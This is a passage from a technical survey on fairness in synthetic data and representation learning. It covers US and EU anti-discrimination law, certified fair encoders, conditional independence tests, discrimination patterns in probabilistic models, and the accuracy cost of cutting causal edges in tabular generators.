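FairPC's guarantee holds only if the firm enters each applicant's sex, and an unqualified woman then scores 0.33 while an unqualified man scores 0.125. US employment law restricts this kind of difference through its rule against disparate treatment. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code) makes it unlawful to refuse to hire someone because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A claimant need only show that the characteristic was "a motivating factor".

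A separate clause prohibits employers from adjusting the results of employment-related tests, or using different cut-off scores, based on the same characteristics. Accepting the highest-scoring half of each sex would violate this clause if the model's score counts as an employment-related test, a term the clause doesn't define. The statute has an exception for jobs that genuinely require a particular sex, religion or national origin, but none for making a model's average scores equal.

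If the firm leaves out sex, it can still face a disparate impact claim under Title VII, which also covers practices that don't refer to sex but disadvantage one sex. With a threshold of 0.5, women's acceptance rate is 67% of men's, which fails the 80% rule. The firm can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, but it can still lose if it refuses to adopt a suitable alternative. Business necessity is not a defence against a claim of intentional discrimination, so the firm can't rely on it to justify using sex to remove the gap.

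US credit rules moved further in this direction in April 2026, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the amendment removed the "effects test" and stated that the Act does not recognise liability for disparate impact. It also stopped lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special purpose credit programmes, which extend credit to disadvantaged groups. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* gives 21 July 2026 as the effective date and notes that courts may not agree with the CFPB's interpretation. Under the amended regulation, a US lender has less legal reason to remove a gap in approval rates, and using race or sex to remove it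 remains risky.

European law has a similar asymmetry. The EU's racial equality directive of 2000 allows an employer to justify indirect discrimination by showing that a practice is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim, but it provides no such general justification for direct discrimination. In 2011, the European Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums.

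A builder who can't use S at decision time can cut edges under Proposition 1 instead, but this loses the proxies. FairPC keeps the proxies by using each one differently for each group, which a rule against disparate treatment may forbid.

### Leakage in the variational fair autoencoder

The averaging identity also applies to models that produce a new representation of each record instead of a score. Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, present a model that describes each record with a code z, a short list of numbers. It generates data in two steps:

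1. Draw z from a fixed distribution p(z) that doesn't depend on S.
2. Draw the features x from p(x | z, s), which a neural network called the decoder computes.

So z ⊥ S holds for any decoder weights. To encode an existing record, one reverses the second step and asks which codes could have produced it. If the encoder computed the exact answer p(z | x, s), and records came from the model, the codes would follow the same distribution in each group:

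Σₓ p(z | x, s) · p(x | s) = p(z)

Neither condition holds exactly in practice. A second neural network, the encoder, only approximates p(z | x, s), and the records come from real people rather than from the model. Louizos and colleagues also train the code to predict the label Y, and they point out that this can be another way for information about S to leak into the code if Y is related to S.

They therefore kept the model's structure and added a penalty called maximum mean discrepancy. It transforms the codes with many functions, averages the results for each group, and measures the distance between the two sets of averages. With suitable functions and unlimited data, the distance is zero only if the groups' codes have the same distribution. They tuned the penalty's weight, β, on validation data.

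On a dataset of patients where S was age, a linear classifier and a random forest could both recover some information about age from the codes of the model without the penalty. With the penalty, only the random forest did better than chance. Louizos and colleagues also measured two gaps separately, one in average predicted probabilities and one in yes-or-no predictions. On the Adult dataset, the penalty considerably reduced both.

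The penalty can leave much of the information about S in the codes. In a test on photographs of faces, S was the direction of the light, with five possible values. A linear classifier identified the direction 96% of the time from the original images and 57% of the time from the codes. If the five directions were equally common, random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

Penalizing only the prediction can leave the code more dependent on the protected feature than penalizing the code itself. In Hwa and colleagues' experiment on artificial images, the squared distance correlation between the protected feature and the code was 0.298 when the penalty applied only to the predicted label, and 0.055 when it applied to the code. A builder who plans to release codes for others to use therefore can't rely on the fairness of one predictor's output.

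### Bounding what any adversary can recover

Even if a few classifiers fail to recover S from the codes, another might succeed. In *Fair Normalizing Flows*, Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021) set out to bound how well any possible adversary could recover S. Their encoders are normalizing flows, invertible neural networks designed so that one can compute exactly how they change a probability density.

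The method has one encoder for each group, f₀ and f₁. If pₛ is the density of the features in group s, the density of that group's codes is

qₛ(z) = pₛ(fₛ⁻¹(z)) · |det ∂fₛ⁻¹(z)/∂z|

The first factor is the density at the only record that the encoder maps to z. The second accounts for how much the encoder stretches or compresses the space around that record.

Once q₀ and q₁ are known, so is the best adversary. It guesses whichever group has the higher density at z. Let μ(z) be 1 when an adversary guesses S = 1 and 0 otherwise, and let Δ be the largest difference between the groups' averages of μ that any adversary can achieve. With groups of equal size, an adversary's accuracy is

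½ · (1 + average of μ in group 1 − average of μ in group 0) ≤ (1 + Δ) / 2

A downstream classifier that makes yes-or-no predictions from z is also a function with values 0 and 1, so its parity gap can't exceed Δ, no matter how the user trains it or where they set the threshold.

Training minimises both a differentiable measure of the difference between q₀ and q₁ and the error in predicting the label. Features with a finite number of values don't require a neural network. Balunović and colleagues prove that sorting each group's records by probability and pairing them in that order makes Δ as small as possible.

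In the hiring example, this pairs qualified men with unqualified women, who each make up 60% of their sex, and unqualified men with qualified women, who each make up 40%. An adversary who sees only the pair learns nothing about sex, so Δ = 0. But the code is almost useless for predicting who deserves an offer, because 54% of the people in the first pair do and 44% of those in the second do. The best guess of D_f is right 55% of the time when based on the code, compared with 75% when based on the qualification. To limit this loss, Balunović and colleagues build a second mapping that pairs only records with the same predicted label, and choose between the two mappings at random.

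The bound requires the true densities p₀ and p₁, which a publisher normally has to estimate. If the total variation distance between each estimate and the truth is below ε/2, then

true Δ ≤ estimated Δ + ε

This is the same limit as for FairPC's scores. An error in each group's feature distribution can widen the gap by at most the size of that error. Balunović and colleagues acknowledge that ε is often intractable to compute, so the guarantee strictly applies only to the estimated densities.

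Estimating Δ from samples also introduces error, but this error is easy to control. The paper's formula shows that about 3,500 samples from each group are enough for 95% confidence that the true value is at most 0.05 above the estimate.

They compared their method on Adult with three methods that train an encoder against an adversary: Adversarial Forgetting, MaxEnt-ARL and LAFTR. The table shows the percentage accuracy in predicting income and in recovering S.

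| | Income | S, adversary type used in training | S, other adversary | S, computed bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Forgetting | 86.0 | 66.7 | 74.5 | none |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 85.9 | 50.0 | 85.2 | none |
| LAFTR | 86.1 | 72.1 | 84.6 | none |
| Fair Normalizing Flows | 84.4 | – | 59.6 | 61.1 |

The type of adversary used in training could not recover S from MaxEnt-ARL's codes, but an adversary that first applied a simple preprocessing step recovered it 85% of the time. The computed bound of 61.1% corresponds to Δ = 0.22, so a downstream classifier could still have a parity gap of 22 percentage points.

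The adversary's 59.6% on real data is consistent with the bound but can't confirm it, because a different adversary might do better. The experiment also covered only the features that Balunović and colleagues kept. They dropped some uninformative features and divided continuous ones into categories, which made the densities easier to estimate. Choosing an encoder for each new person requires knowing that person's S, so the method has the same legal difficulty as FairPC. The variational fair autoencoder's encoder also takes S as an input.

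### Certificates from finite data

*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) later criticised the reliance on estimated densities because high-confidence estimates are possible only under restrictive assumptions, such as that the density changes smoothly. FARE avoids the problem by limiting the code to a finite number of cells. A decision tree assigns each person to a cell using the features alone, so S isn't needed once the tree is built.

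With k cells, the best adversary's accuracy on groups of equal size is

½ · Σᵢ max(P(cell i | S = 0), P(cell i | S = 1))

If the cells in the hiring example are "qualified" and "not qualified", this is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. The largest possible parity gap is then 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, which is the gap the threshold of 0.5 produced.

FARE estimates each cell's mix of groups from data not used to build the tree, then replaces the estimates with the upper ends of confidence intervals. This gives an upper bound, with 95% confidence, on the parity gap of any classifier that uses the cells. The bound requires independent samples from the population but no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

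On the patient dataset, a classifier trained on one set of FARE's cells was 79.3% accurate and had a parity gap of 26.2 percentage points. The certificate for these cells was 39.1 points. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 other classifiers on the same cells, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all had gaps below the certificate. Other certificates were much looser. In one test on a new prediction task, the measured gap was at most 20 points and the certificate was 73.

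*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces FRG, a method that lets the user choose the largest acceptable parity gap and the confidence level. FRG learns an encoder on one part of the data and trains an adversary to recover S from the encoder's codes. It then uses held-out data to compute an upper confidence limit on the gap that the adversary produces. If the limit exceeds the acceptable gap, FRG returns no encoder. It doesn't try again on the same held-out data, because repeated attempts would eventually pass by chance.

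Luo and colleagues tested FRG and six earlier methods on three datasets, training each method on 20 random samples. With the confidence level set at 90%, FRG kept the gap within the user's limit at least 90% of the time. Four of the earlier methods met the limit on validation data but often exceeded it on new data, even for the same prediction task. FARE also kept its gaps small, but the upper bounds it certified were often several times larger than the limit.

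FRG's tighter limits depend on a stronger assumption, that its adversary is the best possible one. In practice, FRG uses a neural network trained to approximate that adversary. MaxEnt-ARL's result shows that an adversary can badly underestimate what another could recover, although FRG at least trains its adversary separately after the encoder is finished. FARE's certificate is better when a publisher needs protection against unknown users, if it is tight enough to be useful. Unlike FARE's encoder, FRG's can take S as an input.

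### Population shift

These guarantees apply only to the population that supplied the data. Suppose the firm's model fits its current applicants perfectly, and the firm then opens an office in a region where 20% of female applicants hold the qualification instead of 40%, with nothing else changed. Women's average score falls to 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.33 = 0.42 while men's stays at 0.50, and fitting the original data better couldn't have prevented this.

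A change in the proportion of women among applicants does no harm by itself, because the identity compares averages within each sex. Changes in the outcome a user wants to predict don't affect a guarantee about codes either. Luo and colleagues note that FRG tolerates changes in the outcome, but leave changes in the features or S to future work.

Proposition 1 is less sensitive to changed probabilities, because it requires only that the independences it assumes still hold in the new population. But its guarantee also fails if a variable that was unrelated to sex among the original applicants is related to sex in the new region.

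### Biased labels

A closer fit can make decisions less fair if the labels are biased. Suppose a firm had 100 male and 100 female applicants, 50 of each deserved an offer, and its recruiters made offers to all 50 of those men but only 30 of those women. A classifier that reproduced these records exactly would satisfy equalised odds with respect to the recorded offers. But its true positive rate among the applicants who deserved an offer would be 100% for men and 60% for women.

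FairPC tries to correct such records by inferring D_f, but the averaging identity can hold even when the inferred D_f is wrong. If D_f is independent of S, so is its opposite, so a model that reversed every decision would still give both sexes the same average score.

### Intersecting groups

Requiring D_f ⊥ sex does not restrict how D_f depends on race. Adding D_f ⊥ race as a separate requirement still leaves combinations such as black women unprotected. To protect them, the builder has to treat sex and race as one sensitive attribute with a value for each combination. In FairPC, this means tying the weights at the root so that the share of deserving people is the same in every combination.

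This brings back the problem of fit. Two sexes, five racial groups and 40 countries of origin make 400 combinations, and a dataset may contain only a few people from many of these groups. The model will fit P(x | s) poorly for those groups, so the identity will be a poor guide to their real average scores. The user would also have to enter every one of these attributes for each applicant.

Equal overall averages can even require differences within subgroups. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this in medical images with LEACE, a method that edits the images' numerical codes so that their averages are the same for each value of S. In one experiment, S was whether a patient had a chest tube, and the codes were meant for diagnosing a collapsed lung. Suppose 80% of patients with a tube have the condition, compared with 20% of those without, and a score based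 on the codes is one point higher for patients with the condition. Patients with a tube would then average 0.6 points more. To make the overall averages equal, patients with a tube must score 0.6 points less than other patients with the same diagnosis.

He and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If S and the diagnosis are related, and the codes keep any linear information about the diagnosis, the codes' averages can't be equal across values of S both overall and among patients with the same diagnosis. In the experiment, the edited codes still revealed who had a tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Yet overall, an attack on the codes did worse at identifying patients with a tube than guessing from the diagnosis alone, which would normally suggest that the codes were safe.

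## Testing a finished generator against the requirement

A generator can miss its fairness requirement if, for example, a programmer forgets to tie a weight or the builder misjudges which variables are related in the real population. Four checks, ordered from least to most effort, catch different faults.

| Check | Faults it can reveal | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the graph and parameter ties | A forbidden path, a missing tie | Code that departs from the design |
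| Compute the dependence from the model's probabilities | Coding errors in the model, dependence left by a penalty | Errors in drawing or editing the table |
| Test a sample of records | Errors in drawing or editing the table | Weak dependence, anything about real people |
| Test a downstream classifier on real people | The wrong edge cut, a mistaken real graph, a changed population | Which of these is to blame |

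### Structure and exact dependence

For an undirected graph, the first check is to delete the admissible variables and look for a remaining path from S to Y, as PrivCI does while building its tree. A directed graph requires the d-separation rules instead, because of colliders.

Where the model gives exact probabilities, the second check is to compute the conditional mutual information between S and Y given A:

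I(S; Y | A) = Σ P(s, a, y) · log [ P(s, y | a) / (P(s | a) · P(y | a)) ]

The sum runs over all combinations of values. It is zero if S ⊥ Y | A and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats and equals the average log-likelihood per record lost by using the best model that satisfies the independence. The value is zero for the original hiring table and 0.051 nats for the firm in the DECAF example, which favoured men at both levels of qualification.

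A dependence of zero can come from the data rather than the structure. The seven-number hiring model also gives zero when fitted to the original table, because those data happen to satisfy conditional parity. To check whether the structure is responsible, the builder can replace the free parameters with random numbers and compute the dependence again. If it is, every draw gives zero, apart from rounding error. If FairPC's four root weights were untied, random values would, with probability 1, leave D_f dependent on S.

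DECAF has no explicit probabilities, but the builder can run a similar test by fixing the noise, the surrogate and the permitted inputs, switching the record's S, and checking that the outcome stays the same.

### Estimating the dependence from a sample

The third check uses only the synthetic table, so it also works for generators that produce nothing but samples. The auditor puts the table's proportions into the formula above, as *Structure Selection for Fairness-Constrained Differentially Private Data Synthesis* does to measure violations in PrivCI's output.

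This estimate is almost always above zero, even under independence. It can't be negative, and it equals zero only if the proportions match perfectly in every admissible cell, meaning every combination of admissible values. Chance differences between men and women push it up whichever sex they favour. Under independence, 2n times the estimate approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (|S| − 1)(|Y| − 1)|A| degrees of freedom, where n is the number of records and |·| counts categories. The mean of that distribution is its degrees of freedom, so the bias is about

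(|S| − 1)(|Y| − 1)|A| / (2n)

With binary S and Y, 50 admissible cells and 5,000 records, the bias is 50 / 10,000 = 0.005 nats. If men and women were equally common, a true value of 0.005 nats would correspond to offer rates of 55% and 45% in every cell, so an auditor who ignored the bias could mistake a fair generator for one with a 10-point gap.

A permutation test allows for the bias:

1. Estimate the conditional mutual information from the table.
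2. Within each admissible cell, shuffle the values of S among the records, leaving A and Y alone.
3. Estimate it again, and repeat the shuffle 999 times.
4. Count the shuffled estimates that are at least as large as the original, add one, and divide by 1,000. The result is the p-value.

Each shuffled table has the same numbers of men, women and offers in each cell as the original, so its estimate has the same upward bias. If S ⊥ Y | A holds, the original arrangement is no more likely than any of the shuffled ones, and a p-value of 0.05 or less occurs at most 5% of the time. Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2021), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, note that when the conditioning variable is discrete, this limit on false alarms holds for any test statistic, under weak assumptions.

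Small cells provide little evidence. Suppose a cell contains two men and two women, and only the men got offers. There are six ways to assign the sexes, and two of them give a dependence this strong, so the p-value for this cell alone is one third. A cell with only one sex contributes nothing. A high p-value may therefore just mean that the table has too few records. Unlike an auditor of real hiring decisions, someone with access to the generator can draw a million records, which cuts the bias in the example to 0.000025 nats.

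### Continuous admissible variables

Incomes and test scores may never repeat exactly, which leaves no cells to shuffle within. Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (*Annals of Statistics*, 2020) that this problem has no general solution. Suppose all the variables are continuous and a test has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm under every conditionally independent distribution. Then, however strong the dependence and however large the sample, the test also has at most a 5% chance of detecting any real dependence, which is no better than ignoring the data and reporting dependence 5% of the time.

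*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the difficulty. Two variables are built from a random number C by adding separate noise to its thirtieth decimal digit. They look strongly dependent and C looks irrelevant, yet the two variables are independent given C. Nobody could distinguish this case from real conditional dependence without knowing to look at that digit.

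Shah and Peters show that the result requires only the conditioning variable to be continuous. Kim and colleagues show that the same difficulty arises with discrete variables that have so many values that records rarely share one. An audit with 1,024 admissible cells and a few hundred applicants is close to that case.

Practical tests therefore assume that the probabilities change smoothly with A. The simplest ones divide A into bins and shuffle within each bin. Bins that are too wide cause false alarms. Suppose a firm treats applicants with equal scores equally, but the men in the 60–70 band mostly score near 70 and the women near 60. Men will get more offers within the band, and the test will report a dependence. Kim and colleagues point out that a larger sample can make such false alarms more likely, because the test becomes sensitive enough to detect the differences within bins. Narrower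 bins reduce the problem but leave fewer people to compare in each bin.

A common choice is about n^(2/5) bins for n records, or 30 bins for 5,000 records. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, study a much finer division, in which the auditor sorts the records by A and shuffles only within neighbouring pairs. They show that the test loses only limited power even with bins this small, if the distribution of the other variables changes smoothly with A.

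Other tests use regression. Shah and Peters' method predicts S from A and Y from A, then checks whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. It is valid if the predictions are good enough, which roughly means that the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the sample size. But it averages over A, so it can miss a firm that favours men among high scorers and women among low scorers. Kernel tests, which compare many transformations of the variables, can detect such patterns. Errors in the regressions cause these tests' false alarms, according to He and colleagues, who also found that tuning a test for greater power can make false alarms more frequent. *The Generalised Kernel Covariance Measure* (Bergen and Sejdinovic, 2026) allows other regression methods in a kernel test. In its simulations, versions with tree-based regressions often controlled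 false alarms better than leading alternatives.

A structural guarantee follows from the model's factorisation and needs no test, so Shah and Peters' theorem doesn't weaken it. The theorem does limit what anyone can establish about the real population, including the separations that Proposition 1 assumes. An auditor who finds no dependence between sex and loan approval given exact income has to state the smoothness assumption behind that finding. The lender could instead define the requirement by income band from the start, which would make it testable but treat everyone in a band as equally qualified.

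Shah and Peters note that conditional independence is still testable if the distribution of one variable given the conditioning variable is known. A builder whose model can compute P(s | a) can therefore redraw S from this distribution instead of shuffling it, which gives a valid test of the synthetic table even when A is continuous.

### A classifier tested on real people

If a builder wants demographic parity and cuts S → B in the chain S → B → Y, the generator will pass all three checks so far. S and Y are separated in its graph, their exact dependence is zero, and a large sample will show only chance differences. But a classifier trained on the table still had a parity gap of 40 percentage points among real people, which only the fourth check detects.

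For this check, the auditor trains several kinds of classifier on the synthetic table and compares their positive rates between groups of real people whose data wasn't used to fit the generator. For conditional parity, the auditor compares groups within admissible cells. The comparison should cover several thresholds, since equal average scores don't imply equal decisions. The auditor can measure the gap in positive rates without the real people's outcomes, but needs those outcomes to measure accuracy, which matters because a classifier that has learned almost nothing also has a small gap. A comparison with equally noisy data helps show whether a small gap comes from the fairness requirement or from the classifier having learned little.

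If a gap remains, the classifier may have learned a chance pattern from a small table, or the builder may have relied on a wrong graph. Training on a larger synthetic table should remove a gap caused by chance but not one caused by a wrong graph.

### Confidence intervals for a dataset's fairness

An ordinary confidence interval for a classifier's gap accounts only for which people were in the test set. It treats the classifier as fixed, although different training data would have produced a different one. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker, 2026) instead estimates the gap in the population that produced the data. For demographic parity, this is the difference between the groups' averages of P(Y = 1 | x), the true probability of a positive outcome given a person's features other than S.

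They fit two models on one part of the data, one to predict the outcome from the features and the other to predict S from them. On the rest of the data, they average the predicted outcomes in each group and add a correction. The correction for women, for instance, averages the outcome model's errors over everyone, giving more weight to people whose features are common among women. The corrected estimate converges to the truth if either model does, but a valid confidence interval generally requires both models to be accurate.

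In simulations with no real gap, the ordinary intervals often excluded zero because the classifier had learned a chance pattern. Testing the same classifier on more people could make this worse, since the interval narrowed around the wrong value. The corrected intervals contained the true gap more often.

On the Adult dataset, Rudoler and colleagues estimated a gap of 18.0 percentage points between men and women (95% interval 17.0 to 19.1). The conditional mutual information between sex and income given the other features was only 0.0008 nats (0.0003 to 0.0014). Sex adds little to a prediction that already uses the other features, but those features differ between men and women, so a test of unawareness alone would miss most of the disparity.

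The interval for conditional mutual information is unreliable at exact independence, the case that matters most for a structural guarantee. Its standard error comes from a first-order approximation, and the first-order term is zero at independence. On a dataset of law students, the interval ran from −0.0002 to 0.0005, although conditional mutual information can't be negative. For discrete admissible variables, the permutation test is a better check for independence.

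An interval computed from a synthetic table describes the generator's distribution. Drawing more synthetic records narrows it without adding any information about real people.

### Discrimination patterns

Tests on real people usually use complete records. A generative model can also make decisions from partial ones, by averaging over whatever is missing. Choi, Farnadi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Fair Naive Bayes Classifiers by Discovering and Eliminating Discrimination Patterns*, look for cases in which disclosing a sensitive attribute changes such a decision. If y is the information already given, x the sensitive information and d a favourable decision, x and y form a discrimination pattern when

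|P(d | x, y) − P(d | y)| > δ

for a chosen threshold δ.

Group parity covers only the case where y is empty. In the earlier example, half of each sex deserves an offer and D_f ⊥ S holds exactly, but an unqualified applicant who doesn't state their sex has a score of 0.25. Disclosing that he is a man lowers it to 0.125, which is a discrimination pattern for δ = 0.1. Under conditional parity, sex can still affect the score when the qualification is missing. In the original hiring table, sex makes no difference once the qualification is known, but someone who leaves it blank has a 28% chance of an offer, which rises to 34% after disclosing that he is a man or falls to 22% after disclosing that she is a woman.

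The number of patterns grows exponentially with the number of features. COMPAS has seven features and about 15,000 patterns, while German Credit has twenty features and 23 billion patterns. Choi and colleagues search them by branch and bound, adding one feature value at a time and calculating an upper limit on the change that any further additions could produce. If the limit is below δ, the algorithm skips them. The limit is easy to calculate in a naive Bayes model because the algorithm can find the most extreme value of each feature separately.

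On German Credit, the search found the largest change after visiting about one in 13 million of the possible patterns. On COMPAS, an ordinary naive Bayes model had 2,695 patterns with δ = 0.1. The largest change was 0.42, but it applied to only 0.02% of people. In a ranking based also on how many people each pattern affects, the top pattern had a change of 0.19 and applied to 3.3% of people.

Choi and colleagues remove the patterns by adding the worst one as a constraint, refitting the model and searching again. On COMPAS, three constraints eliminated all 2,695 patterns, and accuracy fell from 0.880 to 0.879. They caution that the resulting group fairness holds only if the naive Bayes assumption holds.

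Selvam and colleagues extended the search to probabilistic circuits. They trained circuits on COMPAS before and after a standard repair that reduces the relation between the features and the sensitive attributes:

| Repair strength | Parity gap | Patterns, δ = 0.05 | Patterns, δ = 0.1 | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.183 | 3,866 | 1,761 | 0.372 |
| 0.90 | 0.016 | 488 | 11 | 0.112 |
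| 0.95 | 0.019 | 659 | 64 | 0.225 |
| 1.00 (full) | 0.022 | 578 | 34 | 0.123 |

All the repaired versions have a parity gap of about 2 points and satisfy equalised odds exactly, yet each has hundreds of patterns. There are fewer separate problems than patterns, because patterns overlap. In another COMPAS circuit, 512 of the 1,164 patterns extended a single pattern, in which people with a low-to-medium supervision level disclosed that they were unmarried.

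The exact search saves less work in circuits than in naive Bayes models. On COMPAS it took about 24 seconds, while checking every pattern took 40. Selvam and colleagues developed a faster method that builds patterns at random, favouring additions that produce large changes. In ten minutes on Adult, it found about 113,000 patterns with δ = 0.05, three times as many as the exact search, but random sampling can't certify that a model has no such patterns.

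These patterns matter only if the decision maker enters S, as FairPC requires.

### Unequal quality across groups

A generator can also produce men and women in the right proportions but model one group much worse than the other. Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026), in *Equalized Generative Treatment*, prove that correct proportions don't prevent this, even when the overall error is small. In their example with two equally common groups, an overall error of 1 can consist of an error of 0.02 for one group and 1.98 for the other.

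They then tested generators of faces and short biographies, after correcting the proportions of men and women. They measured precision, the share of generated items that fall within the range of real ones, and recall, the share of real items that fall within the range of generated ones. For faces, precision differed between the groups by up to 3.2 percentage points and recall by up to 7.7. For biographies written by language models, the differences reached 25.4 and 15.1 points. Precision was usually higher for women, and recall was usually higher for men.

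In one face generator, training to minimise the error of the worst-modelled group reduced the precision gap between groups from 2.0 to 0.1 points and the recall gap from 4.2 to 0.2, but recall for the better-modelled group fell from 91.7% to 86.6%. The gains for biographies were much smaller.

*Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* reports similar differences in synthetic tables. Its experiments used nearly 490,000 US census records, with about ten times as many white people as black people. The private synthesizer AIM, with ε = 1, gave these results:

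| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from real data, pairs of columns (0–100) | 2.86 | 3.03 | 8.60 | 8.80 |
| AUROC lost by training on synthetic data (points) | 1.20 | 1.56 | 2.04 | 1.91 |

Part of the difference in the first row would appear even with a perfect generator, because small samples from the same distribution differ more than large ones. Sample size can't explain most of the difference, since the best generator in the study reduced the distance for black people to about 3.

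The paper identifies several causes. Small groups have less reliable counts, and privacy noise is larger relative to those counts. A graph that is adequate for the majority may also be too simple for a minority whose variables are related in more complicated ways.

Fitting a separate generator to each group avoids the problem of a shared graph. With ε = 10, it reduced the distance for black men from 8.22 to 4.44. With ε = 1, the distance fell only to 8.12, and the AUROC loss rose from 2.04 to 2.55 points. Separate generators also give each group its own outcome probabilities, so a builder who needs S ⊥ Y | A would have to constrain those probabilities to be equal across groups given A.

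## What the constraint costs, compared with correcting later

A generator can pass all four checks and still be a poor choice because its table is useless for prediction or because a simple correction to the finished classifier would have worked as well. Most of the evidence on both points comes from Golob and colleagues, who did 2,640 runs of ten generators in four families. They ran each generator on Adult and COMPAS with no cut and with each of the unawareness, conditional and parity cuts. They used three choices of sensitive and admissible variables and five random seeds, and ran the six private generators at three privacy budgets.

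### Cutting edges in diffusion models and TabPFN

Golob and colleagues kept DECAF's arrangement of one network per column but replaced the networks.

One replacement is a diffusion model. During training, it adds random noise to real values and learns to predict that noise. To generate a value, it starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step. Each column has a small denoising network that also takes the column's parents as input. When a parent is cut, the network receives a surrogate value in its place, as in DECAF.

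The other is TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on about 130 million artificial datasets. It reads a whole table as a set of examples and predicts a column for new rows without further training. Tugnoli, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Improving TabPFN's Synthetic Data Generation by Integrating Causal Structure*, explain that TabPFN normally generates each column from all the columns before it. If a collider comes before its causes, small prediction errors can make independent causes look related. They avoid this by giving TabPFN only each column's parents. Golob and colleagues do the same, and for a severed parent they use that parent's value from a randomly chosen row.

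Because TabPFN needs no retraining, a publisher could also easily drop the parent column from both the examples and the new rows when cutting its edge. This would avoid unfamiliar combinations such as "woman, husband", but the remaining columns could then act as proxies for the dropped one, as they do after retraining without an edge. TabPFN has no differential privacy guarantee because it takes the real table as input.

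For MST and two other marginals-based synthesizers, PrivBayes and PrivSyn, the cut is a path check like the one in PrivCI, run before the synthesizer measures each pair of columns.

### Matched pairs

Changing the random seed can affect a generator's results as much as a cut does. Suppose one seed gives a parity gap of 0.20 without the cut and 0.12 with it, and another gives 0.14 without and 0.07 with. Comparing the first seed's cut run with the second seed's uncut run would make the cut appear to reduce the gap by only 0.02, when it reduces it by 0.08 for the first seed and 0.07 for the second.

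Golob and colleagues compare each run with an uncut run that uses the same dataset, generator, privacy budget, choice of variables and seed. They leave out pairs in which the uncut table gives a classifier an AUROC of 0.6 or less, because a small gap means little when a classifier predicts so poorly.

### Results on Adult and COMPAS

This table gives the results for Adult, with the private generators at ε = 10. The researchers trained the classifiers on synthetic data and tested them on real data. Training on real data instead gives an AUROC of 0.863.

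| | No cut: gap | No cut: AUROC | Conditional: gap | Conditional: AUROC | Parity: gap | Parity: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginals-based | 0.210 | 0.794 | 0.125 | 0.737 | 0.103 | 0.640 |
| Diffusion | 0.159 | 0.805 | 0.039 | 0.622 | 0.025 | 0.493 |
| TabPFN | 0.200 | 0.846 | 0.081 | 0.655 | 0.056 | 0.489 |

The conditional cut removes 76% of the gap for diffusion and lowers AUROC by 0.183. For the marginals-based synthesizers, it removes 41% and lowers AUROC by 0.057. With the parity cut, classifiers trained on the diffusion and TabPFN tables do no better than chance. The unawareness cut changes the gap by only 0.001 for these two families, presumably because proxies such as marital status remain.

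The marginals-based synthesizers probably keep more of both the gap and the accuracy because their cut is weaker. The other families use a hand-drawn graph, where the conditional cut disconnects income from marital status. The path check in the marginals-based synthesizers only separates sex from income within the model, so marital status can stay linked to income and act as a proxy for sex, as in the first PrivCI tree.

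Ordinary measures of data quality hardly reflect these losses. The average distance between real and synthetic distributions over pairs of columns rose by only 0.001 with the conditional cut and 0.003 with the parity cut. In a table of 14 columns, only 13 of the 91 pairs include the outcome, so the average may barely change even when the outcome becomes unpredictable.

The cuts were less effective on COMPAS. Each cell gives the parity gap, with AUROC in brackets.

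| | No cut | Unawareness cut | Conditional cut | Parity cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginals-based | 0.234 (0.662) | 0.192 (0.666) | 0.178 (0.644) | 0.168 (0.626) |
| GANs | 0.254 (0.653) | 0.216 (0.649) | 0.219 (0.620) | 0.160 (0.554) |
| Diffusion | 0.218 (0.647) | 0.156 (0.633) | 0.159 (0.601) | 0.137 (0.515) |
| TabPFN | 0.338 (0.693) | 0.226 (0.676) | 0.225 (0.633) | 0.104 (0.536) |

The conditional cut removes between 14% and 33% of the gap, though for the GANs the confidence interval for the reduction includes zero. In the three families with a hand-drawn graph, it removes no more of the gap than the unawareness cut and lowers accuracy more.

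The measure may be part of the reason. In two of the three choices of variables, the number of prior offences is admissible, so the conditional cut deliberately leaves any disparity that passes through that number, and the parity gap counts this disparity as a failure. Golob and colleagues also measured conditional parity, and report that the conditional and parity cuts improved it in every family on both datasets.

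A tighter privacy budget did not make the cuts less effective. Across the private generators, the average gap after the conditional cut was between 0.09 and 0.13 at ε = 1, 10 and 1,000.

### The cost of each edge

Golob and colleagues divided the effects of the conditional cut by the number of edges it removed. "After training" refers to the GANs and diffusion models, and "before training" to the marginals-based synthesizers.

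| | Adult: gap removed per edge | Adult: AUROC lost per edge | COMPAS: gap removed per edge | COMPAS: AUROC lost per edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut after training | 0.031 | 0.043 | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| Cut before training | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.008 |

Removing an edge after training lowers AUROC about 2.5 times as much, on average, as excluding it beforehand, for about the same reduction in the gap. The proposed explanation is that cutting an edge gives a trained network unfamiliar combinations of parent values. A synthesizer that excludes a pair of variables in advance fits its whole model without that pair.

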